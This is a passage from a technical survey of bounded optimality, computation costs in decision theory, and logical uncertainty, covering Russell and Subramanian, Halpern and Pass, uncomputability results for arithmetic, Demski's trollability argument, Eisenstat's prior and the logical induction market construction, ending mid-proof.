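A slow program is less valuable because the environment keeps changing while it runs. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move if it had enough time, but its clock would run out first.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, can hold at most 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of them must do as well as any other in tournament chess. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalls wanting a definition of intelligence that would "necessarily have a solution", as this problem does. Finding the solution is much harder, and Russell and Subramanian did not claim to have found the best chess program for such a machine.

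### The mail sorter

They did find the best program for a simpler task, in which a machine sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. The machine must act when the next letter arrives, and the arrival time is unpredictable. It can run several recognition programs in turn, and at the deadline it uses the answer of the best one that has finished.

Suppose three recognisers have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs the first recogniser and then the second, it has an answer of quality 0.2 between 2 and 7 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after that. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The most accurate recogniser alone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the next letter usually arrives before it finishes. Russell and Subramanian give the two-step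 sequence as optimal, though the second recogniser alone also scores 0.25. If the first recogniser's quality were 0.3, the sequence would score 0.30 and beat any single recogniser.

In a simulation with 40 possible neural networks and an average of 10 seconds between letters, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Finding the best sequence is also manageable for the designer, because an algorithm can do it in time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of recognisers and L is the sum of their running times.

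For larger tasks, exact optimality is too strict, since it can depend on trivial details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be program l's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times faster. Program l has the property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

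$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n)$$

An average-case version compares expected results instead. The slack makes it possible to build a program that works for any deadline by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another. If the real deadline t falls between 2^(j−1) and 2^j, the program for 2^j is at least as good as anything that fits within t. Running everything up to and including that program takes less than 2^(j+1), which is at most 4t, so a machine four times as fast finishes in time. The slack also makes the definition less useful for logical uncertainty, because the worst-case condition applies only above n₀ and so doesn't constrain how a program answers any one question.

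### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, put the cost of computing into the agent's utility. The agent chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. Given an input t, machine M has an output O and a complexity C, such as its running time. Its expected utility is

$$EU(M)=\sum_{s,t}\Pr(s,t)\;u\big(s,\,t,\,O(M,s,t),\,C(M,s,t)\big)$$

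The state s covers everything the agent is unsure about, including how long M will run and whether its answer will be right.

Their main example, which Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, work out with specific payoffs, is guessing whether a number is prime. The input is a random odd number of about 100 binary digits. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. A machine that stops almost at once pays nothing for its time, but any longer computation costs 2, and no primality test is fast enough to be free. About 2.9% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so the main options compare as follows:

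- Testing the number earns 2 − 2 = 0.
- Always answering "composite" earns 0.971 × 2 − 0.029 × 1,000, or about −27.
- Always passing earns 1.

The best machine always passes. Guessing would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were below 1 in 1,002. A logically omniscient agent, which would not need to compute anything, would earn 2 every time.

The same model gives a price for information that makes a computation easier. Halpern and Pass define the value of computational information as

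$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_M \mathbb{E}[u_M\mid q]\Big]-\sup_M\mathbb{E}[u_M]$$

where q is what the agent learns and u_M is the utility of using machine M. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1 million, its combination is 40 binary digits long, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. The chance of opening the safe is then about one in a million, which is worth about 95 cents. Someone who knows the first 20 digits has only 2²⁰ combinations left and is certain to succeed, so those digits are worth almost the full million. The usual value-of-information calculation gives them no value, because they do not change the probability of any candidate for the secret.

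### When no equilibrium exists

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In ordinary games with finitely many players and moves, one always exists if players may randomise. Halpern and Pass show that there can be no equilibrium when randomising lowers a player's payoff. One example is rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, where each player loses 1 point for using a program that always makes the same move and 2 points for using one that randomises.

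1. Suppose a player randomises. Some fixed move does at least as well against the opponent and costs 1 less, so the player would switch to it.
2. In an equilibrium, therefore, both players make fixed moves.
3. At least one of them is not winning, and that player would switch to the move that beats the other's.

No pair of programs survives all three steps. The problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, because a program that tosses at most T fair coins gives each move a probability of m/2^T for some whole number m, which never equals 1/3. But players can get very close to 1/3, so there are approximate equilibria in which nobody can gain much by switching. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising is free and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, with finitely many inputs and computable payoffs.

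Penalties for computation can also create equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, standard theory has both players always defect, but in experiments people often cooperate. "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, which requires no memory if the game displays that move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires counting rounds. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, the late defection gains 2, discounted to 2δ^N after N rounds. For 100 rounds and a discount factor δ of 0.9, that is about 0.00005, so even a tiny penalty for using memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium.

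This explanation is attractive but too easy to produce. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a modeller can make any computable strategies an equilibrium by penalizing all the alternatives heavily enough. But they suggest testing the memory explanation by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether they cooperate less.

### The class of problems

In the primality game, the agent chooses a machine before seeing the number. If it saw the number first, the best machine would print the correct answer immediately and earn 2, as Halpern and Pass point out. The same thing happens under Russell and Subramanian's definition if the only environment is a bet on the 87,653rd digit of π. The best program has the right digit built in, but a designer who has not calculated the digit cannot tell which program that is, so logical omniscience is now required of the designer rather than the agent.

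Halpern and Pass address this by including both states in which the number is prime and states in which it is composite, although one kind is impossible. The modeller has to supply probabilities for these states, as with Yudkowsky's node for the product, so the approach no longer avoids credences about mathematical facts.

The alternative is to average over a set of numbers that includes the given one, but the answer then depends on which others the designer includes. Halpern and Pass consider how much an agent should pay for a fast, perfect primality test when a right answer earns 10 and passing earns 1. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10. If every number below 2⁴⁰ is equally likely, fewer than 4% are prime, and always answering "composite" earns about 9.25, so the test is worth at most 0.75. If half the numbers are prime and the rest are composites that are hard to recognise, an agent without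 the test can do no better than pass. The test is then worth 9, even though the given number could be the same in both cases.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, has a simpler example. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Kosoy starts with the proportion of primes among numbers of that size, rules out the factors 2, 3 and 5, arrives at about 22% (nearer 24% without rounding), and takes the bet. Anyone who kept dividing would get a series of different answers:

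| Numbers of similar size with | Proportion that are prime |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 6% |
| No factor of 2, 3 or 5 | 24% |
| No factor up to 13 | 33% |
| No factor below 271 | About 62% |

The next division shows that 7614829 is not prime, because it equals 271 × 28099. Each figure is a correct frequency for its class, and the narrowest class contains only the number itself, where the frequency is 0.

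Bounded optimality helps to choose among these classes. If the program will be given random seven-digit numbers and has time for three divisions, its best plan is to divide by 2, 3 and 5 and bet based on the results. The resource limit therefore determines how far to narrow the class. The odds at which the program switches sides of the bet give its implicit credence, and further computation changes that credence in a definite way. So the approach can pass all three tests once the designer has specified a machine, the payoffs and a starting class.

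The approach does not determine the starting class. For licence plates, random numbers are a sensible choice, unless the friend only offers bets on plates he has already checked. For a single mathematical conjecture, it is much less clear what else the class should contain. It might contain all conjectures that have passed many numerical checks, or only those in the same branch of mathematics, and the proportion that turn out true may differ between the two. Kosoy doubts that a statement such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability at all, partly because nobody can say in advance how long a bet on it would take to settle.

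### Is the best program enough?

Russell comes closest to treating bounded optimality as a full answer. Someone who wants to build a machine that acts well needs a separate theory of credences about mathematics only if it helps to find a better program. Russell and Subramanian were cautious, saying that their proposal to define artificial intelligence as the study of bounded optimality "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

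In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer object that the approach moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who also has limited time and may face the same paradoxes of self-reference. Like the training of the tornado program, the designer's work is easier to justify for a program that will sort millions of letters than for a problem that will arise only once.

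Their alternative is an agent that learns from a sequence of decisions. On each round t, it chooses between a sure payment x_t and a ticket that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π. Each hypothesis recommends a choice and promises a reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get, the agent may keep rejecting it only if tests show that the rewards fall short of what it promises. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the ticket delivers this reward on average, so the agent must eventually expect at least about 1/2. Another hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x_t. With both hypotheses, the agent must take the ticket when x_t is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above, on all but a vanishing fraction of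 rounds.

The designer doesn't have to supply a probability for the digits, but the guarantee holds only in the limit, and the agent could lose its first million bets. The sequence also partly replaces the earlier class of problems, since the agent learns about one digit from its experience with others. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that no theory can determine how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

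*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises Halpern and Pass for continuing to use probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations, because estimates made with limited resources cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability. On a related point, Halpern and Pass concede that their model counts the computation used to run a machine against a player, but not the computation used to choose the machine or work out how likely it is to succeed. If the model counted those calculations too, it would no longer be clear what an "optimal" choice was for someone who had not yet done them.

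Another objection is that people may need to understand a program, and not only know that it performs well. In a 2016 document on Open Philanthropy's website, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a theory of reasoning under deductive limits would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand in a principled way. Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee that people can understand the best program, and Russell and Subramanian themselves expected the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane".

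### Recent uses

Much of the recent work applies these ideas to people. In *Humans*, Griffiths relates bounded optimality to his own approach, resource rationality, which explains mental shortcuts as good uses of limited cognitive resources. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource rationality includes the cost of thinking in an agent's utility function, and that some AI safety proposals have adopted it because AI systems have to serve people with limited cognitive abilities. The approach's predictions depend on how the modeller represents the cost of thinking. According to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), models by Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and Jian-Qiao Zhu can predict either a rule of thumb or a muted response to new evidence. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds a general model of limited memory, which earlier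 work had largely neglected.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes judging whether an AI agent's decision was correct given the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), "bounded" describes an agent's failure rate compared with an optimal agent, on goals up to a certain complexity, rather than a limit on its computation.

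*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures wasted effort by comparing the effort an agent used on a task with the minimum required, as defined by an oracle. An agent that uses five times the minimum does poorly on this measure, even if its answer is right. The measure is useful for test tasks where the minimum is already known. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem has no such oracle, so it cannot use the minimum to decide when to stop thinking.

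## Why no computable probability distribution respects all of arithmetic

Given enough time, a program can calculate coherent credences for any finite Bayesian network, but no program can compute a coherent set of credences covering every sentence of arithmetic, even with unlimited time for each credence.

The proof assumes that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. A sentence is a theorem if PA proves it and refutable if PA proves its negation. A coherent distribution must assign probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence.

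1. Suppose a program computes coherent credences to any desired accuracy. Calculating a credence to within 1/4 and comparing the estimate with 1/2 is then a test that always finishes. It answers "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.
2. Write a program D that applies this test to the sentence "D outputs 0". (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) If the answer is "yes", D outputs 1. If it is "no", D outputs 0.
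3. PA proves the result of every calculation that finishes. So if the answer is "yes", PA refutes "D outputs 0", and the answer should have been "no". If the answer is "no", PA proves the sentence, and the answer should have been "yes".

No such test exists, so no such program exists either. Logicians describe the theorems and the refutable sentences as recursively inseparable.

The result depends on assigning probabilities to every sentence in the language of arithmetic. A program that can calculate any digit of π has coherent credences about all the digits, and the obstacle there is the amount of computation, as it is in a Bayesian network. Uncomputability arises from sentences such as "this program eventually halts", because there is no limit on how long one may have to search to settle them. The result also doesn't affect credences about observations alone. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora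 Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, argue that computable probability theory is a good model of bounded reasoners who learn from a stream of data. A computable prior is easy to find in that setting. For example, a fair coin gives every sequence of n tosses probability 2⁻ⁿ.

### The Gaifman condition

Mercier and colleagues ask how far from computable a coherent distribution has to be. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two requirements for any logic of induction. Its language should be rich enough for science, which means including arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

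Logicians measure accessibility by counting alternating quantifiers. A Σ₁ sentence states that some number has a property that a program can check, as in "this program halts after some number of steps". A Π₁ sentence states that every number has such a property, as in "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every number there is another", as in "above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two". Each further alternation between "every" and "some" gives a higher level. A distribution is arithmetically definable if a formula at some level of this hierarchy specifies its values.

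In the framework of Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. The third axiom is the Gaifman condition, which Gaifman had introduced in 1964:

$$P(\exists x\,\psi(x))=\sup_n P\big(\psi(0)\lor\psi(1)\lor\dots\lor\psi(n)\big)$$

Suppose ψ(x) means that x is a counterexample to some conjecture. If the probability of a counterexample among the first n numbers rises towards 0.1 as n grows, the probability that there is any counterexample must be 0.1. This condition is natural if 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only objects. Mercier and colleagues prove that it then follows from the other two axioms.

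No distribution of this kind is arithmetically definable. The true sentences of arithmetic are the ones it gives probability 1, so a formula for its values would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define that. Gaifman and Snir knew this, and proposed to count a distribution as definable if a formula gives its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth bird is a white swan". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the numerals, and that the proposal therefore abandons the reason for having a rich language.

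Requiring probability 1 only for theorems, rather than for every truth, does not help while the Gaifman condition remains. If a Π₁ sentence is true, PA proves each of its instances, so for every n, the probability of a counterexample among the first n numbers is 0. By the Gaifman condition, the probability that any counterexample exists is therefore 0, and the Π₁ sentence has probability 1. This applies even to true Π₁ sentences that PA cannot prove, such as the consistency of PA. Repeating the argument one quantifier at a time gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

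Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the condition and keep only the requirements that concern proof, which amount to coherence. A distribution may then give "PA is inconsistent" a positive probability while giving probability 0 to each statement that a particular number codes a proof of a contradiction. Definable distributions of this kind exist. One construction goes through all the sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. The distribution that gives accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0 is coherent. Conditioning cannot change a distribution that contains only zeros and ones, but it can change a mixture of several. If two such distributions have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, a sentence accepted only in the first has probability 0.3 in the mixture.

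These probabilities are computable in the limit, which puts them at level Δ₂ of the arithmetical hierarchy. A program can treat a sentence as irrefutable until it finds a refutation, then revise that decision and all the later ones that depended on it. Its answer for each sentence changes only finitely often, but there is no general way to tell when the last change has happened.

No such distribution exists lower in the hierarchy. A program whose estimates only rise towards the true value would be an improvement, because each estimate would be a guaranteed minimum. But P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), so subtracting the rising estimates for ¬φ from 1 gives falling estimates for φ. Running the program on both sentences would therefore produce upper and lower bounds that converge to P(φ), which would make the distribution computable. Mercier and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer argument. They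 extract from any such distribution a computable and complete extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

They consider a prior that is computable only in the limit to be as useless in practice as an undefinable one. They point out that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but usually know something about how fast their methods converge. This objection seems right about the limit itself, but it is less clear that it rules out every program that approaches such a limit, because some may give sensible credences along the way. Logical inductors depend on this, since they are coherent only in the limit.

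### Properties that exclude one another

Some desirable properties conflict even for reasoners that only approach coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 such properties and report that no reasoner can have all three of these: a program can approximate its credences, its credences are coherent in the limit, and it is "Gaifman inductive", meaning that its credence in a true Π₁ sentence approaches 1 as it sees more and more of the sentence's instances.

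The program D shows why if we give it an oracle that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. D can then calculate any limit that an ordinary program approximates, because it can check whether the estimates will ever again move by more than a given amount. Facts about which programs run forever are Π₁ sentences, so a Gaifman-inductive reasoner ends up certain of them, and coherence then makes it certain of whatever D outputs. But D can calculate the reasoner's final credence in "D outputs 0" and do the opposite of what the reasoner expects.

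Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that weakening the coherence requirement does not remove the problem. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *New report* (2014), a computable reasoner that converges on believing true Π₁ sentences, and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences. A typical Π₂ sentence is "This program halts on every input." So the reasoner generalises correctly from examples to Π₁ sentences, but becomes almost certain that some true Π₂ sentences are false. Such a reasoner cannot be non-dogmatic, which means avoiding extreme credences in any sentence without a proof or disproof.

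*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, defines a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's theorem as showing that no program can approximate this prior.

Gaifman inductivity is probably the least harmful of these properties to give up. It resembles ordinary scientific induction, but it requires certainty in the limit, and a reasoner who has checked a trillion cases of a general claim and keeps its probability at 0.99 has made no obvious mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues give it up, so their reasoner may never become fully convinced that PA is consistent, however long it goes without finding a contradiction.

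An obstacle remains even without the requirement of computability. Garrabrant's 2015 paper *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* considers functions that give the probability of any sentence conditional on any theory. It proves that no coherent function of this kind assigns probability 1 only to the sentences that the theory proves.

### Why conditioning on proofs can make credences swing

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains why a reasoner's credences can swing wildly when it conditions a computable prior on each new theorem. Someone who chooses which proofs to present can push a credence up and down for as long as they like without stating a falsehood. Demski credits the version of the argument given here mainly to Garrabrant.

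Credences are propositionally coherent if they obey the laws of probability for all logical relations that can be checked with truth tables. A program can satisfy this requirement because it can treat a sentence such as "every number has property ψ" as a single unit. Suppose a program computes such credences exactly, as fractions, and gives no theorem probability 0. Let a be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

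1. Some theorem t has P(t | a) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2, and comparing with 1/2 would separate the two sets.
2. Since t is a theorem, "a implies t" is a theorem too, and somebody can prove it to the reasoner. This rules out the possibility that a is true and t false.
3. At least half of a's probability was in that possibility, while "not a" loses nothing. The odds on a therefore fall by at least half:

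$$\frac{P(a\mid a\to t)}{P(\lnot a\mid a\to t)}=\frac{P(a\land t)}{P(\lnot a)}\le\frac12\cdot\frac{P(a)}{P(\lnot a)}$$

One such proof lowers a credence of 1/2 to 1/3 or less, and ten lower it to 1/1,025 or less. Theorems of the form "not a implies t" raise it again in the same way. If PA neither proves nor refutes a, the credence can keep falling and rising forever.

The first step also implies that any computable prior assigns very low credence to some theorems. Some theorem t₁ has a credence of at most 1/2, some theorem t₂ has a credence of at most 1/2 given t₁, and so on. The conjunction of 20 such theorems is itself a theorem, and its credence is below one in a million.

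Each individual update looks reasonable. Demski compares such an update to learning of the Banach–Tarski theorem, which uses the axiom of choice to divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who found that result unbelievable might well lose some confidence in the axiom. But a computable reasoner always has more surprising consequences left to discover, on both sides of any question it has not settled.

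The manipulation is a problem even if beliefs about undecidable sentences hardly matter, because it also works on decidable ones. A proof will eventually correct the credence in a decidable sentence, but the credence would be useful before the proof arrives, when it can still be manipulated. This doesn't require a malicious opponent. Demski mainly worries that reasoners might mislead themselves by the order in which they look for proofs.

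MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* relates the problem to a familiar failure of Bayesian statistics. When none of the hypotheses in a prior is correct, the posterior can oscillate forever. Suppose a statistician considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds follow a random walk that keeps returning to even and moving far away in both directions. A computable prior over arithmetic is in a similar position, because no computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of the axioms.

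Demski tried two repairs, and neither worked. The first was to condition on "t is provable" instead of on t. This changes which sentences somebody can manipulate, but a version of the same argument applies. The second was to model the person choosing the proofs, just as one would discount a handful of red balls from somebody known to be picking out red ones. According to *You can’t beat a troll by predicting it*, a prior that includes such a model is uncomputable, is incoherent, or cannot become fully confident in patterns that hold without exception. This is true even when the reasoner has much more computing power than the person choosing the proofs. Demski extended this work in 2020 in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, which argues that selected evidence causes mathematical problems for Bayesian reasoning.

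### Eisenstat's repair

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the endless swings, and Demski presented it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability. The procedure draws sentences from μ one after another and discards any that contradict the ones already kept, according to truth tables. The credence in a sentence S is the probability that S appears somewhere in the infinite sequence of kept sentences.

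Demski had already used a process like this. Eisenstat's innovation was to treat the sequence as the order in which proofs arrive. When somebody proves t, the reasoner conditions on "t was the next sentence drawn", and not merely on "t is true". As long as truth tables leave S open, either S or its negation could be drawn next, so

$$\mu(S)\;\le\;P(S)\;\le\;1-\mu(\lnot S)$$

No sequence of proofs can push the credence outside these bounds. The credences also converge. For any sentence S that is never settled, there is a large finite set of unsettled sentences such that the imagined draws will almost certainly decide S before they leave the set. A set of k sentences has only 2ᵏ combinations of truth values, so the proofs eventually stop ruling out combinations. Later theorems then have almost no effect on the credence in S. The limit depends on which theorems eventually appear but not on their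 order, and it is coherent if all the theorems of PA appear.

This disproves the idea that any computable prior that learns mathematics by conditioning must have credences that swing forever, but the bounds may be very loose. If μ(S) is 0.001 and μ(¬S) is 0.0005, the credence in S can be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.9995. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out that the probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 1/ε sentences can have a value of ε or more. For example, at most 1,000 sentences can have a lower bound of 0.001 or more. For all the others, somebody could still produce swings that are large for any practical purpose, though not endless.

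The stability also limits what the reasoner can learn. It believes that theorems are draws from a fixed distribution, so a long run of theorems of one kind does not lead it to expect more of them. Computer scientists doubt that P = NP partly because so many of the ways it could have been true have failed. Under Eisenstat's prior, such failures count for much less, because however many there are, the next draw could still be "P = NP". The mechanism that caused the swings had also let failed predictions count against a conjecture. A later post, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, starts to enrich the prior by drawing programs that print lists of sentences. Earlier work had used such programs to give positive probability to an infinite list, which a reasoner needs in order to take seriously a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as PA.

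### Asking for less than omniscience

Philosophers have mostly responded by weakening what coherence demands. Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal arose from a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity implied this drift, physicists took the drift as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the drift, and conditioning on something already certain does not change any probabilities.

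Garber answered that they had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the drift. He added sentences of the form "T implies E" to the language and treated each as a unit with no internal structure. He mainly required that anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" also be certain of E. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in T, and considers the implication 60% likely if T is true and 30% likely if it is not. Discovering the implication raises the credence in T to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 1/3. This explains how the discovery could count as evidence, but the 60% and 30% are the physicist's own judgments. If the two figures were reversed, the discovery would count against the theory, and Garber's requirement would allow this.

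Richard Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2021) builds a more general account on Hacking's work. A reasoner distributes credence over all the worlds they have not yet ruled out, including impossible ones, such as a world where 678 × 987 = 669168. Credences must obey the laws of probability relative to those worlds. When the reasoner learns a logical fact, they eliminate some of the worlds and condition on the rest. Yudkowsky's node for the product is a small example of the same idea.

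Accounts like this face an objection about betting. Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who breaks them. Ellery Eells noted in 1990, as Garrabrant and colleagues report, that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only an omniscient reasoner is safe. The reply that follows from Hacking's approach is that the reasoner does not lose in every world they still consider possible. This is a fair defence of someone who has not multiplied two large numbers, but it would also protect someone who has not noticed that "A and not A" is false. Pettigrew therefore adds an account of when logical ignorance is irrational, and keeps full omniscience as the standard for agents with no computational limits.

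Mercier and colleagues also suggest using impossible worlds and requiring that P(B | A, A → B) = 1. If the arrow is the ordinary truth-table conditional, every propositionally coherent distribution already meets this requirement wherever the conditional probability exists. Demski's theorem applies to these distributions, so the probabilities of a computable prior over impossible worlds can still oscillate forever if the prior covers all of arithmetic, is propositionally coherent and learns by conditioning on theorems.

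Restricting the number of sentences does prevent this. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, Gaifman (2004) proposed that a reasoner's credences should obey the laws of probability only over a limited collection of sentences and relative to a limited ability to deduce. With k sentences there are at most 2ᵏ worlds, and each informative theorem permanently eliminates at least one, so the credences must eventually settle. They can still swing widely before then, and the problem can return if the collection keeps growing. Like Garber's and Pettigrew's accounts, Gaifman's proposal lets the reasoner start with almost any credences.

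In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) consider a program that assigns a credence to every sentence and revises its credences in stages. If a fast algorithm can list triples of sentences, one for each stage, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each triple is true, the program's credences in the three must add up to nearly 1, but only at late enough stages. This holds even if the proofs for the later triples are far too long to find in time. For example, if a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, the reasoner must eventually treat "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" as mutually exclusive without running f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this requirement. But credences of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy it as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do, and it sets no deadline by which the credences must start adding up to nearly 1.

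## How logical induction works and what it guarantees

Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in two sentences can respect every known logical relation between them and still be a poor guide to which one is true. The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues treats each credence as a price at which anyone may buy or sell bets on the sentence, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

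Only an omniscient reasoner can meet de Finetti's similar requirement. The logical induction criterion is weaker because it allows finite losses and has to hold only against bettors with limited computing time.

### The parts of the market

Logical induction divides time into numbered days. A deductive process is a program that produces a finite set of sentences D_n for each day n. Each set contains all the earlier ones and represents what someone has proved by that day. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

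A market is a program that, on each day n, gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a rational number from 0 to 1. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, so the price acts as the reasoner's credence. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. Writing out the credences separates what the reasoner already thinks from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones if the sum is long.

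A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day. It is efficiently computable if it outputs the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares to buy in each sentence, with negative numbers for selling. The formula can use addition, multiplication, maximums and a restricted kind of division, so the number of shares changes continuously with the prices. For example, a strategy might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by 0.1, the strategy buys 0.1 shares of φ and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ", for a profit of 0.01 whether φ is true or false.

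Traders hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so the definition needs a way to value them. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and passes every check that truth tables can make. A world that contradicts arithmetic can therefore remain plausible for a long time. Let T_i be a trader's trade on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and consider the set of all values that its holdings could have:

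$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

### One trade

Suppose the price of "the program outputs 0" is 0.70 and the price of "the program outputs 1" is 0.60. A trader sells one share of each and receives 1.30. The program cannot output both numbers, so the trader pays out at most 1.00. The trader makes a profit of at least 0.30 without knowing what the program computes.

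Until the deductive process establishes that the two sentences exclude each other, a world in which both are true is still plausible, and in that world the trader has lost 0.70. After that, the trader is ahead by at least 0.30 in every plausible world, even if nobody runs the program to the end for another century.

Exploitation requires gains without limit, so a single profit of 0.30 does not count. But if the prices stayed at 0.70 and 0.60, the trader could repeat the trade every day and earn 0.30 each time at no further risk. A logical inductor must therefore correct these prices eventually. If the market made the same mistake about a new program each day, the trader should wait for one pair to be confirmed before selling the next, because holding a thousand unconfirmed pairs at once would put 700 at risk. The trader would still exploit the market if the mistake kept recurring.

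A trader can profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but cannot settle either one, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30. The shares cost 5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is in D_n, they are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The construction has to solve a circular problem because the prices and the trades depend on each other.

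No price protects the market from a trader that buys one share of φ if the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. At any price below 0.5, the trader gains more than 0.5 if φ is true, and at any other price it gains at least 0.5 if φ is false. This is why the definition of a trader requires trades to vary continuously with prices. If the number of shares bought instead falls steadily from 1 at a price of 0.4 to −1 at 0.6, the trader makes no trade at 0.5, so the market cannot lose to it at that price.

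The general argument uses a rule for adjusting prices. Let V be a list of possible prices for today, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at those prices. The rule is

$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\varphi)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi)+T(V)[\varphi])\big)$$

It raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, lowers the price of whatever the trader would sell, and keeps every price between 0 and 1.

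1. A strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, so the possible prices form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The rule maps this cube continuously into itself.
2. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such map leaves at least one point where it is.
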